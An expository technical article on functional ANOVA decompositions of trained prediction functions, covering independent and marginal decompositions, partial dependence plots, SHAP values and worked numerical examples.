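# Functional ANOVA of trained prediction functions and the feature-importance scores built on it

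## What it means to split a trained predictor into parts

Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, writes a function of several variables as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, one function for each variable, one for each pair of variables, and so on up to a function of all the variables at once. Statisticians devised it to study estimators and experiments, and engineers later applied it to computer simulations. In machine learning, it helps explain trained models that are too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Many common scores for ranking a model's inputs by importance summarize the terms of this sum. Examining the terms usually reveals why two scores rank the same inputs differently.

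### The predictor and its features

Suppose a bank has fitted a model to its past loans that estimates an applicant's risk of default from their income, age and debts. Once trained, the model is a fixed function f, the predictor, of d features x1, ..., xd, so the same applicant always gets the same estimate. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, treat f as a black box, which means they can query it at any point but know nothing of its architecture.

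The function is fixed, but its inputs vary from applicant to applicant. The feature distribution is the joint probability distribution of the features, which gives the frequency of every combination of values. The expectation of a quantity is its average over this distribution, and a conditional expectation is the average over only the cases where certain features have stated values. The variance of a quantity is its average squared difference from its expectation. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their differences from their expectations. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, and when it is zero the quantities are called uncorrelated. Features are independent when the values of some carry no information about the values of the others, which is a stronger condition than zero covariance.

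### The expansion

The idea was applied to tables before functions, in the classical analysis of variance. The slides *Understanding functions by sampling, part I* (2012) split a table of potato yields with three rows and four columns. The overall average is 123. The row averages differ from it by −13.0, −6.4 and 19.4, and the column averages by −1.1, 5.4, −17.6 and 13.3. If rows and columns acted separately, the cell in the third row and second column would hold 123 + 19.4 + 5.4 = 147.8. It holds 160.9, and the remaining 13.1 is the interaction of that row with that column.

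For a predictor, functions take the place of the row and column effects:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + ... + f_12...d(x1, ..., xd)

Here the first sum runs over single features and the second over pairs. Each term is a component, and f_S is the component that depends only on the features in S. A component of one feature is a main effect, and a component of two or more is an interaction, which is meant to hold what remains after removing the lower-order components. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (2021) explains that the name functional ANOVA comes from using such an expansion to see how a function's variance is distributed across interactions of different orders; with categorical features, functional ANOVA reduces to the classical ANOVA table.

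The decomposition has one component for every subset of the features, including the empty subset, whose component is the constant. Each feature is either in a subset or out of it, so d features give 2^d components. Three features give eight components, made up of the constant, three for single features, three for pairs and one for all three together. Ten features give 1,024 components, of which 45 are for pairs, and twenty give 1,048,576.

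No one will inspect a million functions, so the decomposition's usefulness depends on most of them being negligible, which they often are. Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, say that components of at most three features suffice in most applications, and Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and pairs often captured most of the variance of the models they tried. Some models rule out higher-order interactions by construction. For example, a sum of any number of depth-two decision trees contains no interaction among three or more features, because each leaf depends on at most two.

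### Why the split is arbitrary without a rule

An expansion of this form always exists. One can put the whole of f into the last component and set all the others to zero. The difficulty is that there are far too many expansions, which a very small predictor is enough to show:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + x1x2

The obvious reading is that the constant is 0, the main effects are x1 and x2, and the interaction is x1x2. But suppose someone prefers (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) as the interaction. Multiplied out, it is x1x2 − x1 − x2 + 1, and so the main effects and the constant have to make up the difference:

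f(x1, x2) = −1 + 2x1 + 2x2 + (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1)

Both versions give 3 at x1 = x2 = 1 and agree everywhere else, but the main effects are twice as large in the second. If the interaction is (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) instead, the main effects disappear and f = −1 + (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1).

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give the general form, of which these are special cases. For any two numbers α and β,

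f(x1, x2) = −αβ + (1 + β)x1 + (1 + α)x2 + (x1 − α)(x2 − β)

The choice of split changes how important each component appears. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that f has variance 3. In the obvious split, the interaction has variance 1, a third of the total. In the split without main effects, the interaction has variance 3, which is the entire total. In the split with (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), the three components have variances 4, 4 and 3. These add up to 11, nearly four times the variance of f, because the components have negative covariances.

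Different splits of the same predictor can also suggest contradictory descriptions of how its features interact. If the features take only the values 0 and 1, the product in x1 + x2 + x1x2 is the logical AND, equal to 1 when both features are 1, so this split describes a bonus for having both. But (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) is 1 minus the logical OR, and using it as the interaction turns the same predictor into 2x1 + 2x2 minus a penalty for having at least one feature. Lengerich and colleagues use Boolean examples of this kind to show that additive models with identical outputs can invite contradictory interpretations. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in tree ensembles, where a main effect can be moved into an interaction without changing any prediction.

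Splitting f differently can change the size of an interaction, but not whether one exists. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues treat two features as non-interacting if f is the sum of one function that does not depend on x1 and another that does not depend on x2. For any such sum, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is zero. For the predictor above it is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the features interact whatever main effects we choose. Interaction in this sense is a property of the function, unlike correlation, which is a property of the features.

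### What a rule has to fix

Any rule that singles out one expansion needs a feature distribution. One possible rule is that an interaction must average to zero over either of its features while the other stays fixed. Let x1 and x2 be independent. If both have mean 0, x1x2 satisfies the rule. If both have mean 1, x1x2 fails and (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) satisfies it. If both have mean −1, (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) satisfies it, and the predictor has no main effects. Each of the three splits is therefore correct for some population. The main effect of income in the bank's model is likewise defined only for a specified population of applicants.

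A rule must also limit what each component may contain. Lengerich and colleagues show that it is not enough to require every component except the constant to have mean zero. Let both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.25. The interaction (x1 − α)(x2 − β) then has mean 0.25 + αβ, which is zero whenever αβ = −0.25. One solution is α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, which gives the main effects 0.5x1 and 1.5x2. Swapping the two values also satisfies the condition and gives 1.5x1 and 0.5x2. The predictor treats its two features exactly alike, but x2 looks three times as influential as x1 in the first split and a third as influential in the second.

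Stricter rules remove this freedom. The marginal decomposition defines every component through averages of f over the features outside S, using those features' own joint distribution. The conditional decomposition instead uses their distribution given the features in S. The hierarchically orthogonal decomposition requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its features. Under mild conditions, each rule determines the components uniquely. All three give the same components when the features are independent but generally not when they are dependent, and most disagreements in this field start from that difference.

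### A short history

Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces the analysis of variance to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923, who worked with finite tables, and its extension to functions to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Hoeffding's paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied how the variance of U-statistics depends on the sample size; these are estimators that average a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample. I. M. Sobol' arrived at the same decomposition by expanding a function in a basis and collecting the terms that belong to each subset of variables. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, then used it to measure how sensitive a mathematical model is to any group of its inputs, and the 1993 English translation brought the method to engineers who run simulations.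 Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Multivariate Function Estimation*, applied the idea to regression, where features are seldom independent, and proved that the error of the estimate shrinks at a rate governed by the largest number of variables in any one component rather than the total number of variables. Hooker later applied the decomposition to trained black boxes, measuring the effect of dropping interactions in 2004 and proposing a generalized functional ANOVA for dependent features in 2007, out of concern that the usual diagnostics put too much weight on regions where data hardly ever occur. The expansion is also called high dimensional model representation and the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition, among other names.

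### The model and the world

Hooker wanted to understand a function that had already been trained, which is the aim that matters here. Stone used the same expansion to estimate a relation that holds in the world, so the two aims are easy to confuse. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, remarks that a learned function's global properties can help explain its predictions and can also help us understand the system that produced the data. They help with the system only to the extent that the function resembles it. Bastian and Rabitz keep to the narrower aim of explaining the model, and take explanation to mean interpreting a model's output in terms of its input.

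Lengerich and colleagues recall a well-known case in which an additive model fitted to medical records associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. That association accurately describes the model, but it would be absurd as a description of what asthma does to the lungs.

Two predictors can both fit the data perfectly and still have different decompositions. Suppose that x2 equals x1 in every case ever recorded. Then x1 + x2 + x1x2 and 2x1 + x1² make the same prediction for every one of those cases, so no test on such data could distinguish them. But the first function depends on x2 and contains an interaction, while the second does not depend on x2 at all. Which one a training run produces depends on the algorithm rather than the data, and so does whether the decomposition contains an x2 term or an interaction.

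### Three questions behind importance scores

People who ask how important a feature is may want to know how much the predictions vary with it, how much the model's accuracy depends on it, or how much it contributed to one particular prediction. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, address all three questions with one value function, F_S(x), which is the average of f over the features outside S. They measure variation by the variance of F_S over the feature distribution. They measure accuracy by the expected loss of F_S against the true outcome y, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. To explain a single prediction, they evaluate F_S at that case.

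The answers can differ greatly. In the earlier example, f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If the true outcome is y = x2, every term of f containing x1 is error. Averaging f over x1 leaves x2, averaging over x2 leaves x1, and averaging over both leaves 0.

The two features contribute equally to the variation in the predictions, because f is symmetric in them. Once either feature is known, the predictions still have an average variance of 2, out of a total of 3. The features differ in how they affect accuracy. The full model has a mean squared error of 2. With x2 alone the error is 0. With x1 alone it is 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting 0 for everybody. So x1 moves the predictions a great deal, but the model would be more accurate without it. Only the accuracy question involves the outcome y, and its answer concerns how well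 this model uses the feature; another model might use it better.

Any case with x2 = −1 gets the prediction −1 whatever its value of x1, although x1 matters for almost every other case. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore depend on all the feature values of that case, whereas a component f_S takes the same value in any two cases that share the features in S. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, use this difference to distinguish local from global explanations, and they show what a local explanation can leave out. In their example, the predictor is x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, and the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. For the case x1 = 1, x2 = −0.7, the SHAP value of x1, its share of the prediction under a rule from game theory, is exactly zero. In the marginal decomposition,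 the main effect of x1 at that point is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. These two contributions cancel, so someone who saw only the SHAP value would wrongly conclude that x1 had played no part in the prediction.

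## The decomposition when features are independent

When the features are independent, every component can be built from the value function F_S(x), which averages f over the features outside S. Those features have the same distribution whatever values the features in S take, so there is only one distribution to average over. F_S is therefore also the conditional expectation E[f | X_S], where X_S stands for the features in S.

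### Building the components from averages

The construction starts with the overall mean:

f_0 = E[f]

The main effect of a feature is the change in the average prediction once its value is known:

f_i(x_i) = E[f | x_i] − f_0

For two features, take the average prediction given both and subtract everything already accounted for:

f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[f | x_i, x_j] − f_0 − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j)

The component for a larger set of features is likewise the average of f given those features, minus the components of all the set's smaller subsets. The full set leaves no features to average over, so its component is f minus all the other components, and the components sum to exactly f.

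O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, works through a small example. Two features, x1 and x2, each take the values a, b and c with equal probability, and the predictor is 1 if both are c and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1/9. The average prediction is 1/3 when x1 is c and 0 when it is not, so the main effect of x1 is 2/9 at c and −1/9 elsewhere. The main effect of x2 is the same. The constant and the main effects add up to 5/9 when both features are c, 2/9 when one is, and −1/9 when neither is. The predictor's actual values are 1, 0 and 0, so the interaction is the difference, which is 4/9, −2/9 and 1/9 respectively.

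Every component except the constant is a deviation from an average, so its sign can be unexpected. SLDS LMU's *Theory of Standard fANOVA*, a set of lecture slides, uses the predictor 2 + x1² − x2² + x1x2, with each feature spread evenly over the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The average of x1² is then about 36.67, so the main effect of x1 is x1² − 36.67. At x1 = 5 and x2 = 10 the prediction is −23, which splits into a constant of 2, main effects of −11.67 and −63.33, and an interaction of 50. The main effect of x1 is negative even though x1² adds 25 to the prediction, because 25 is below the average of x1².

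### The closed form

Substituting the earlier components into the later ones leaves only averages of f. For a pair the result is

f_12 = F_12 − F_1 − F_2 + F_0

where F_0 is the overall mean, and for three features it is

f_123 = F_123 − F_12 − F_13 − F_23 + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 − F_0

The general formula is

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[f | X_T], summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of features in S, and both S itself and the empty set count as subsets.

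The alternating signs come from inclusion-exclusion, the method of counting overlapping groups by adding their sizes, subtracting what was counted twice, and adding back what was subtracted too often. Here the overlap arises because F_T contains the components of all the subsets of T. If R is a smaller set inside S that lacks m of its features, then f_R occurs in F_T for each of the 2^m sets T that contain R and lie within S. Half of these carry a plus sign and half a minus sign, so f_R cancels. Only f_S survives, because it occurs in F_S alone. Mathematicians call this way of recovering terms from their sums over subsets Möbius inversion. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that game theorists use the same inversion to separate what a group of players achieves together from what its subgroups achieve.

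The inversion is purely algebraic and does not require independence. It also works if we fix the features outside S at reference values instead of averaging over them, which gives the anchored decomposition. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, treat both as special cases of one construction. Let P_j be an operation that removes the dependence on feature j, either by averaging over it or by fixing its value. Any function g equals P_j g plus the remainder g − P_j g. Splitting f this way for each feature in turn gives 2^d terms, one for each subset, provided the order of the operations does not matter. The component f_S comes from removing the dependence on every feature outside S and keeping the remainder for every feature inside it.

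### Zero averages and zero correlations

Averaging also makes the components uncorrelated, unlike fixing features at reference values. The first step in the proof is to show that a component averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of the others.

If i is a feature in S, then f_S averages to zero over x_i. In the closed form for f_S, O'Donnell's proof pairs the term for each subset T that lacks i with the term for T ∪ {i}, which has the opposite sign. Averaging F_{T ∪ {i}} over x_i gives F_T. F_T does not involve x_i, so averaging leaves it unchanged and each pair cancels. Averaging F_{T ∪ {i}} to get F_T requires independence, and this step generally fails for dependent features.

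The classical table of potato yields has the same property: in its interaction part, each row and each column adds up to zero.

Any two different components, f_S and f_T, are uncorrelated. Since S and T differ, at least one feature i belongs to one set but not the other; suppose it is in S and not in T. If we hold all the other features fixed and average the product f_S f_T over x_i, f_T is constant and f_S averages to zero, so the product averages to zero. This is true for any values of the other features, so the overall average of the product is also zero. The same reasoning shows that f_S is uncorrelated with any function that leaves out at least one feature of S.

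The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice all the covariances. As the covariances are zero,

Var(f) = Σ Var(f_S), summed over all non-empty sets S

In O'Donnell's example with the letters, each of the two main effects has variance 2/81 and the interaction has variance 4/81. These add up to 8/81, the variance of the predictor, so the interaction accounts for half of it.

The variance identity requires only that the components be uncorrelated, and uncorrelated components need not be independent. If x1 and x2 have mean 0, the components x1 and x1x2 are uncorrelated, but the interaction x1x2 is 0 whenever x1 is 0 and can be large when x1 is large. SLDS LMU describes orthogonal components, those whose product averages to zero, as mutually independent, which is too strong.

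The zero averages also make the decomposition unique, provided that f has finite variance. If f had two expansions whose components all average to zero over each of their own features, their difference would be an expansion of the zero function with the same property. Its components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to zero, and every component must therefore be zero (apart from cases of probability zero). This means the zero averages can serve as the definition from which the formulas are derived, as in Sobol′ (2001) for features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sobol′'s earlier papers called the result a decomposition into summands of different dimensions.

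Independence was a natural assumption in the statistical problems that first called for these results, because the variables were separate observations in a sample. Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, used a decomposition of this kind to study the jackknife, which estimates the variance of a statistic by recomputing it with one observation left out at a time. They proved that the estimate tends to be too high. The assumption is much less plausible for a loan applicant's income, age and debts, which all describe the same person.

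### The best additive approximation

The components also show how well a simpler function could imitate f. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, recall that a conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection, so among all functions of the features in S, F_S has the smallest mean squared difference from f.

A similar result holds for additive functions, which are sums of a constant and functions of single features. Write a for the constant plus the main effects of f, and let g be any other additive function. The difference f − a consists only of interactions. The difference a − g is additive, so every interaction is uncorrelated with it. When one squares f − g = (f − a) + (a − g) and takes the average, the cross term disappears:

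E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − a)²] + E[(a − g)²]

The first term on the right does not depend on g, and the second is smallest when g = a. So the constant plus the main effects is the best additive approximation of f, and the mean squared error of this approximation is the total variance of the interactions. Adding all the pairwise interactions gives the best approximation by sums of functions of at most two features each, and the mean squared error is then the total variance of the components of order three and above.

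This gives another reason to prefer one split of x1 + x2 + x1x2 over the others. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction (x1 − α)(x2 − β) has variance 1 + α² + β², which is smallest when α and β are both zero. Lengerich and colleagues note that the functional ANOVA implicitly uses the values that minimize the variance of the interaction. The main effects account for as much of f as possible, and the interaction is what remains.

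Owen (2012), in *Sampling to understand high dimensional functions*, reports shares of variance for a neural network with six inputs. Jiang and Owen had approximated the network in 2001 by a weighted sum of 1,145 products of polynomials, estimating the weights from 500,000 evaluations of the network at independent, uniformly distributed inputs. The main effects accounted for about 79.7% of the variance, including 52.0% from the first input alone, so an additive function would miss about a fifth of it. The main effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for 98.2%. Two of the fifteen pairs contributed about 5.5% each, together more than half of the total from all pairs.

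### A three-feature example

The following predictor is small enough to decompose by hand:

f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

Let the features be independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). Every term of f then averages to zero, so the constant is 0. When x1 is fixed, every term except x1 still averages to zero, because each contains another feature with mean 0. The main effect of x1 is therefore x1, and likewise the main effects of x2 and x3 are x2 and x3.

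With x1 and x2 fixed, the average is x1 + x2 + x1x2, and subtracting the main effects leaves x1x2 as the pair's interaction component. With x1 and x3 fixed, the average is x1 + x3, so that pair has no interaction component, and the pair x2 and x3 has none either. The remaining term, x1x2x3, is the three-way component.

The variance of a product of independent features with mean 0 is the product of their variances, so each of the five non-zero components has variance 1 and f has variance 5. The best additive approximation is x1 + x2 + x3, with a mean squared error of 2. Adding x1x2 reduces the error to 1. The calculation uses only the means and variances, so the features don't need to be normally distributed.

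The features x1 and x3 interact even though the decomposition has no component for that pair. The predictor contains the product x1x3 when x2 = 1 and −x1x3 when x2 = −1. These contributions cancel when averaged over x2, so the interaction appears only in the three-way component.

Now let x2 have mean 1 instead of 0, keep its variance at 1, and change nothing else. Fumagalli and colleagues prove a result that saves repeating all the averages. It applies to multilinear predictors, which are linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. For independent features, one can write each feature as its mean plus a deviation and multiply out, and the resulting terms are the components. Putting x2 = 1 + (x2 − 1) into f gives

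f = 1 + 2x1 + (x2 − 1) + x3 + x1(x2 − 1) + x1x3 + x1(x2 − 1)x3

| Features in the component | Component, x2 with mean 0 | Variance | Component, x2 with mean 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | 1 | 2x1 | 4 |
| x2 | x2 | 1 | x2 − 1 | 1 |
| x3 | x3 | 1 | x3 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | x1x2 | 1 | x1(x2 − 1) | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 0 | x1x3 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | x1x2x3 | 1 | x1(x2 − 1)x3 | 1 |
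| Total | f | 5 | f | 9 |

The distribution of x2 has changed, but the predictor still returns the same output for any given case. Even so, the main effect of x1 has doubled, its share of the variance has risen from 1/5 to 4/9, and an interaction between x1 and x3 has appeared. This happens because x1 acts partly through its products with x2, which average to zero over x2 when x2 has mean 0 but not when it has mean 1.

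The variance shares also depend on each feature's spread. If x2 has mean 0 again but a standard deviation of 2, the five components keep their original formulas. The variance of each component that contains x2 becomes 4, the total becomes 14, and the main effect of x1 accounts for 1/14 of it.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the feature distribution. Lengerich and colleagues compared uniform weights, training-data frequencies and a mixture of both for tree-based models, and found that the choice sometimes changed the components dramatically.

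### Binary features

The decomposition takes an especially simple form when each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin. A component that averages to zero over a fair coin must have opposite values at −1 and 1, so changing any one of its features reverses its sign. Its value at a single point then determines all the others, and the component can only be a number times the product of its features:

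f_S(x) = c_S · (product of the x_i with i in S), where c_S = E[f · (product of the x_i with i in S)]

The variance of this component is c_S². The decomposition is the Walsh–Fourier expansion, the basic tool in the mathematical study of Boolean functions. IBS's *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) starts from the theorem that every real function of n such features has exactly one expansion of this kind. A function is specified by its values at the 2^n possible inputs, and the 2^n products are uncorrelated, so these values determine exactly one coefficient for each product.

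The expansion also removes the ambiguity between AND and OR. Let x1 and x2 be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and put s1 = 2x1 − 1 and s2 = 2x2 − 1, which are −1 or 1. Then

x1 + x2 + x1x2 = 1.25 + 0.75s1 + 0.75s2 + 0.25s1s2

This predictor's interaction is 0.25 when the features agree and −0.25 when they differ, whether one reads the predictor as a bonus for AND or a penalty for OR. Lengerich and colleagues observe that AND and OR are both XOR, the function that checks whether exactly one feature is 1, combined with main effects. The interaction has variance 0.0625 out of a total of 1.1875, or about 5%, compared with a third of the total when the features have mean 0 and variance 1.

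With unfair coins, the products of the raw features no longer average to zero, and one has to subtract each feature's mean first. O'Donnell's selection function shows what this does. It has three features with values −1 and 1, and uses x1 as a switch: the output is x2 if x1 = −1 and x3 if x1 = 1. As a formula,

f = ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2 + ½x1x3

With fair coins, these four terms are the components, and each accounts for a quarter of the variance. If all three features instead equal 1 with probability 0.8, each has mean 0.6 and variance 0.64. The main effects become 0.2(x2 − 0.6) and 0.8(x3 − 0.6), because the switch now selects x3 four times out of five. The main effect of x3 accounts for 64% of the variance, that of x2 for 4%, and each of the two interactions for 16%. The switch x1 determines which feature the output copies, but it has no main effect in either case because x2 and x3 have the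 same mean, so the average output is the same for both values of x1.

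## The marginal decomposition and partial dependence

When features are dependent, "the average of f over the features outside S" can mean two things. The marginal decomposition averages over the other features' own joint distribution, whatever values the features in S take. Its value function is

F_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X_−S)]

where x_S holds the fixed values of the features in S and X_−S stands for all the other features, which vary. In the bank's model, the value function of age at 25 is the average prediction if every applicant were 25 but kept their own income and debts. The components then follow from the same alternating sums as before.

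This way of averaging removes the dependence between the features in S and the rest, but keeps the dependence among the rest. The earlier predictor was x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. If x2 and x3 now have correlation r, while x1 stays independent of both, the average of x2x3 is r instead of 0. The main effect of x1 therefore changes from x1 to (1 + r)x1.

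### Partial dependence plots

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, called the marginal value function partial dependence. He wanted to see what a boosted model, a sum of many small decision trees, had learned, but the method needs only the model's predictions, so it works for any black box. The partial dependence plot of one feature is the curve F_i, the constant plus the main effect. The plot of a pair is a surface that contains the constant, both main effects and the interaction. Isolating the interaction requires subtracting the lower-order effects, as *midr* (2025) points out.

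Friedman tried the plots on two real datasets. The first held the chemical composition of 13,317 garnets, and the model predicted their titanium content. The surface for gallium and zirconium showed a strong interaction. The prediction hardly changed with either element when the other was at its lowest, but changed more strongly as the other increased. The second dataset held 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the model predicted income. Larger trees, which can represent interactions, barely reduced the error, so he used a purely additive model. For such a model, the single-feature curves describe the whole predictor. The curve for age rose to a maximum at 45–54 and then fell.

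Friedman argued that partial dependence completely describes the role of the features in S in two cases: when f is a function of those features plus a function of the others, and when it is the product of two such functions. In the first case, the curve is correct up to an added constant. In the second, it is correct up to a factor, the average of the function of the other features. If that average is zero, the curve is flat and shows no effect, as happens for x1 when f is x1x2 and x2 has mean 0. Friedman also suggested drawing the curve for a few individual observations before averaging, which would reveal the problem. For x1x2, each observation gives a straight line with slope x2, so some lines rise and others fall, and their average is horizontal.

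### Estimating it from data

To estimate F_S at a point, one sets the columns for S to their values at that point in every row of the data, runs the predictor on the altered rows and averages the results. The following table shows this calculation for f = x1x2 and four rows of data, with x1 set to 2.

| Row | x1 | x2 | Prediction | Prediction with x1 set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
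| 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The partial dependence is 0 at x1 = 2 and at every other value of x1, because x2 averages to zero, even though the prediction for every row in the data is 2. The constant is 2, each main effect is 0 − 2 = −2, and the interaction is x1x2 + 2.

Each point on a curve requires one prediction for every row of the data. A curve with 50 points and 10,000 rows takes 500,000 predictions, and a surface on a 50-by-50 grid takes 25 million. Friedman suggested using a random subsample of the rows when this is too slow.

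### A product of two correlated features

The four rows are a small instance of a more general example. Let f = x1x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation r. The average of x1x2 is r, so the constant is r. Fixing x1 and averaging over x2 gives x1 · 0 = 0, so the main effect of x1 is 0 − r = −r, and the same holds for x2. The interaction is what remains:

x1x2 − r + r + r = x1x2 + r

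Both main effects equal the constant −r. The partial dependence curve averages to the mean prediction in a population where x1 and x2 are independent (0 in this example), whereas f_0 is the mean prediction in the real population (r). Subtracting f_0 from the curve therefore leaves −r. Many analysts shift each curve so that it averages to zero over the data, as Friedman did in his plots of income. This hides the −r but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.

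So the components no longer average to zero. Each main effect has mean −r, and the interaction has mean 2r. The components can also be correlated, but this example doesn't show it because its main effects are constants. Fumagalli and colleagues give the components for features with any means. The table compares means of 0 with means of 1, keeping the features' variances and correlation the same.

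| Features in the component | Component, both means 0 | Variance | Component, both means 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | r | 0 | 1 + r | 0 |
| x1 | −r | 0 | x1 − 1 − r | 1 |
| x2 | −r | 0 | x2 − 1 − r | 1 |
| x1, x2 | x1x2 + r | 1 + r² | (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) + r | 1 + r² |
| Sum of the variances | | 1 + r² | | 3 + r² |
| Variance of f | | 1 + r² | | 3 + 2r + r² |

With means of 1, the main effects have covariance r, so the variance of f equals the sum of the component variances plus 2r. If r = 0.5, the component variances sum to 3.25 and f has variance 4.25. If r = −0.5, they still sum to 3.25, but f has variance 2.25. Dividing each component's variance by the variance of f would give shares that sum to 76% in the first case and 144% in the second.

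The main effects also stop being the best additive approximation. With both means 0 and r = 0.5, the additive function 0.4x1² + 0.4x2² − 0.3 explains 64% of the variance of x1x2, because the two features tend to be large together and have the same sign. The partial dependence curves are flat and explain none of it.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much this matters. They added up a model's partial dependence curves, adjusted only the overall level, and checked how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on unseen data. When features are independent, no additive explanation can reproduce more of the variance than this sum does. On their 13 real datasets, curves built from other explanation methods reproduced more in 48% of cases.

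### The constraint that makes it unique

If the components need not average to zero, some other rule has to single them out. Hiabu and colleagues supply one, which they call the marginal identification. Choose any set S of features and average over them, using their joint distribution, while the other features stay fixed. The components that contain at least one feature of S must then add up to zero:

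Σ ∫ f_T(x_T) p_S(x_S) dx_S = 0, summed over all sets T that share a feature with S

Here p_S is the joint density of the features in S. Under independence each of these components averages to zero, but the new rule requires only that their sum average to zero.

The product of two features with means of 0 satisfies this condition. Averaged over x1 with x2 fixed, the main effect of x1 is −r and the interaction is r, whatever the value of x2, so they sum to 0. Averaged over both features, each main effect is −r and the interaction is 2r, so the three terms also sum to 0.

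Equivalently, averaging f over the features in S removes exactly the components that contain any of them and leaves the others unchanged. Averaging over all the features leaves f_0. Averaging over all except x1 leaves f_0 + f_1, which determines f_1, and averaging over all except x1 and x2 then determines f_12. Continuing in this way determines every component uniquely. Hiabu and colleagues prove that every predictor f has exactly one set of components that satisfies the constraint and adds up to f, and that these components are the alternating sums of partial dependence functions. The components don't depend on how f is written, so x1 + x2 + x1x2 and its rearrangement with (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) have the same ones.

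### Features the predictor does not use

Kuo and colleagues proved in 2010 that decompositions of this kind are minimal, a valuable property that holds even when the features are dependent. Minimality means that if f can be written as a sum in which no term depends on all the features in S, then the component f_S is zero, and so is the component of every larger set that contains S. An unused feature therefore has no main effect and no interactions. Likewise, two features that the predictor only adds together have no interaction component, however strongly they are correlated.

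The condition covers every term that contains S, so writing f without a term for S itself is not enough to meet it. The product x1x2 has no separate term for x1 but still depends on x1, so the main effect −r does not contradict the theorem.

Kuo and colleagues considered operations that remove one feature at a time. Averaging jointly over several dependent features is not a sequence of such operations, but a step in the proof by Hiabu and colleagues gives the same result for joint averaging. Suppose a term of f lacks some feature i in S. Its average is the same whether x_i is fixed or averaged out, so the term contributes equally to F_T and F_{T ∪ {i}}. These two enter the formula for f_S with opposite signs, so the contributions cancel. Therefore, only terms that contain all the features in S can contribute to f_S.

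Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, apply this to models that predict the time until an event such as death. They show that if a feature has no direct effect on the logarithm of the momentary risk but depends on another feature that does, its marginal component is zero and its conditional component is not. In the bank's case, if the model never uses an applicant's postcode, the postcode's marginal component is zero, even if postcode predicts income very well.

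### Extrapolation

Partial dependence usually extrapolates, meaning that it evaluates the model at combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur in the data. In the four-row table, setting x1 to 2 produces the pairs (2, −1), (2, −2), (2, 2) and (2, 1), and only the last is in the data. The problem gets worse as the dependence between features gets stronger. When two standard normal features have correlation 0.9, the cases with x1 = 2 have x2 values with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The partial dependence at x1 = 2 uses x2 values from the whole population, and about 83% of these are more than two of those standard deviations from 1.8, compared with 5% for real cases with x1 = 2.

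The training data do little to determine what a model returns at such points. For example, x1x2 and a predictor that returns 2 for every input agree on all four rows, but x1x2 has main effects of −2 and an interaction of x1x2 + 2, while the other predictor has only a constant. *NObSP* (2026) warns that averages over impossible combinations can mislead, and such averages are the only reason the components differ here.

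Someone can also exploit this problem. SHAP values computed from marginal averages have the same problem, so a model can behave one way for real people and another way for the artificial rows that the explanation method creates. Hiabu and colleagues cite experiments by Slack and others in 2020 that used this to hide how much a model relied on a protected feature, such as gender.

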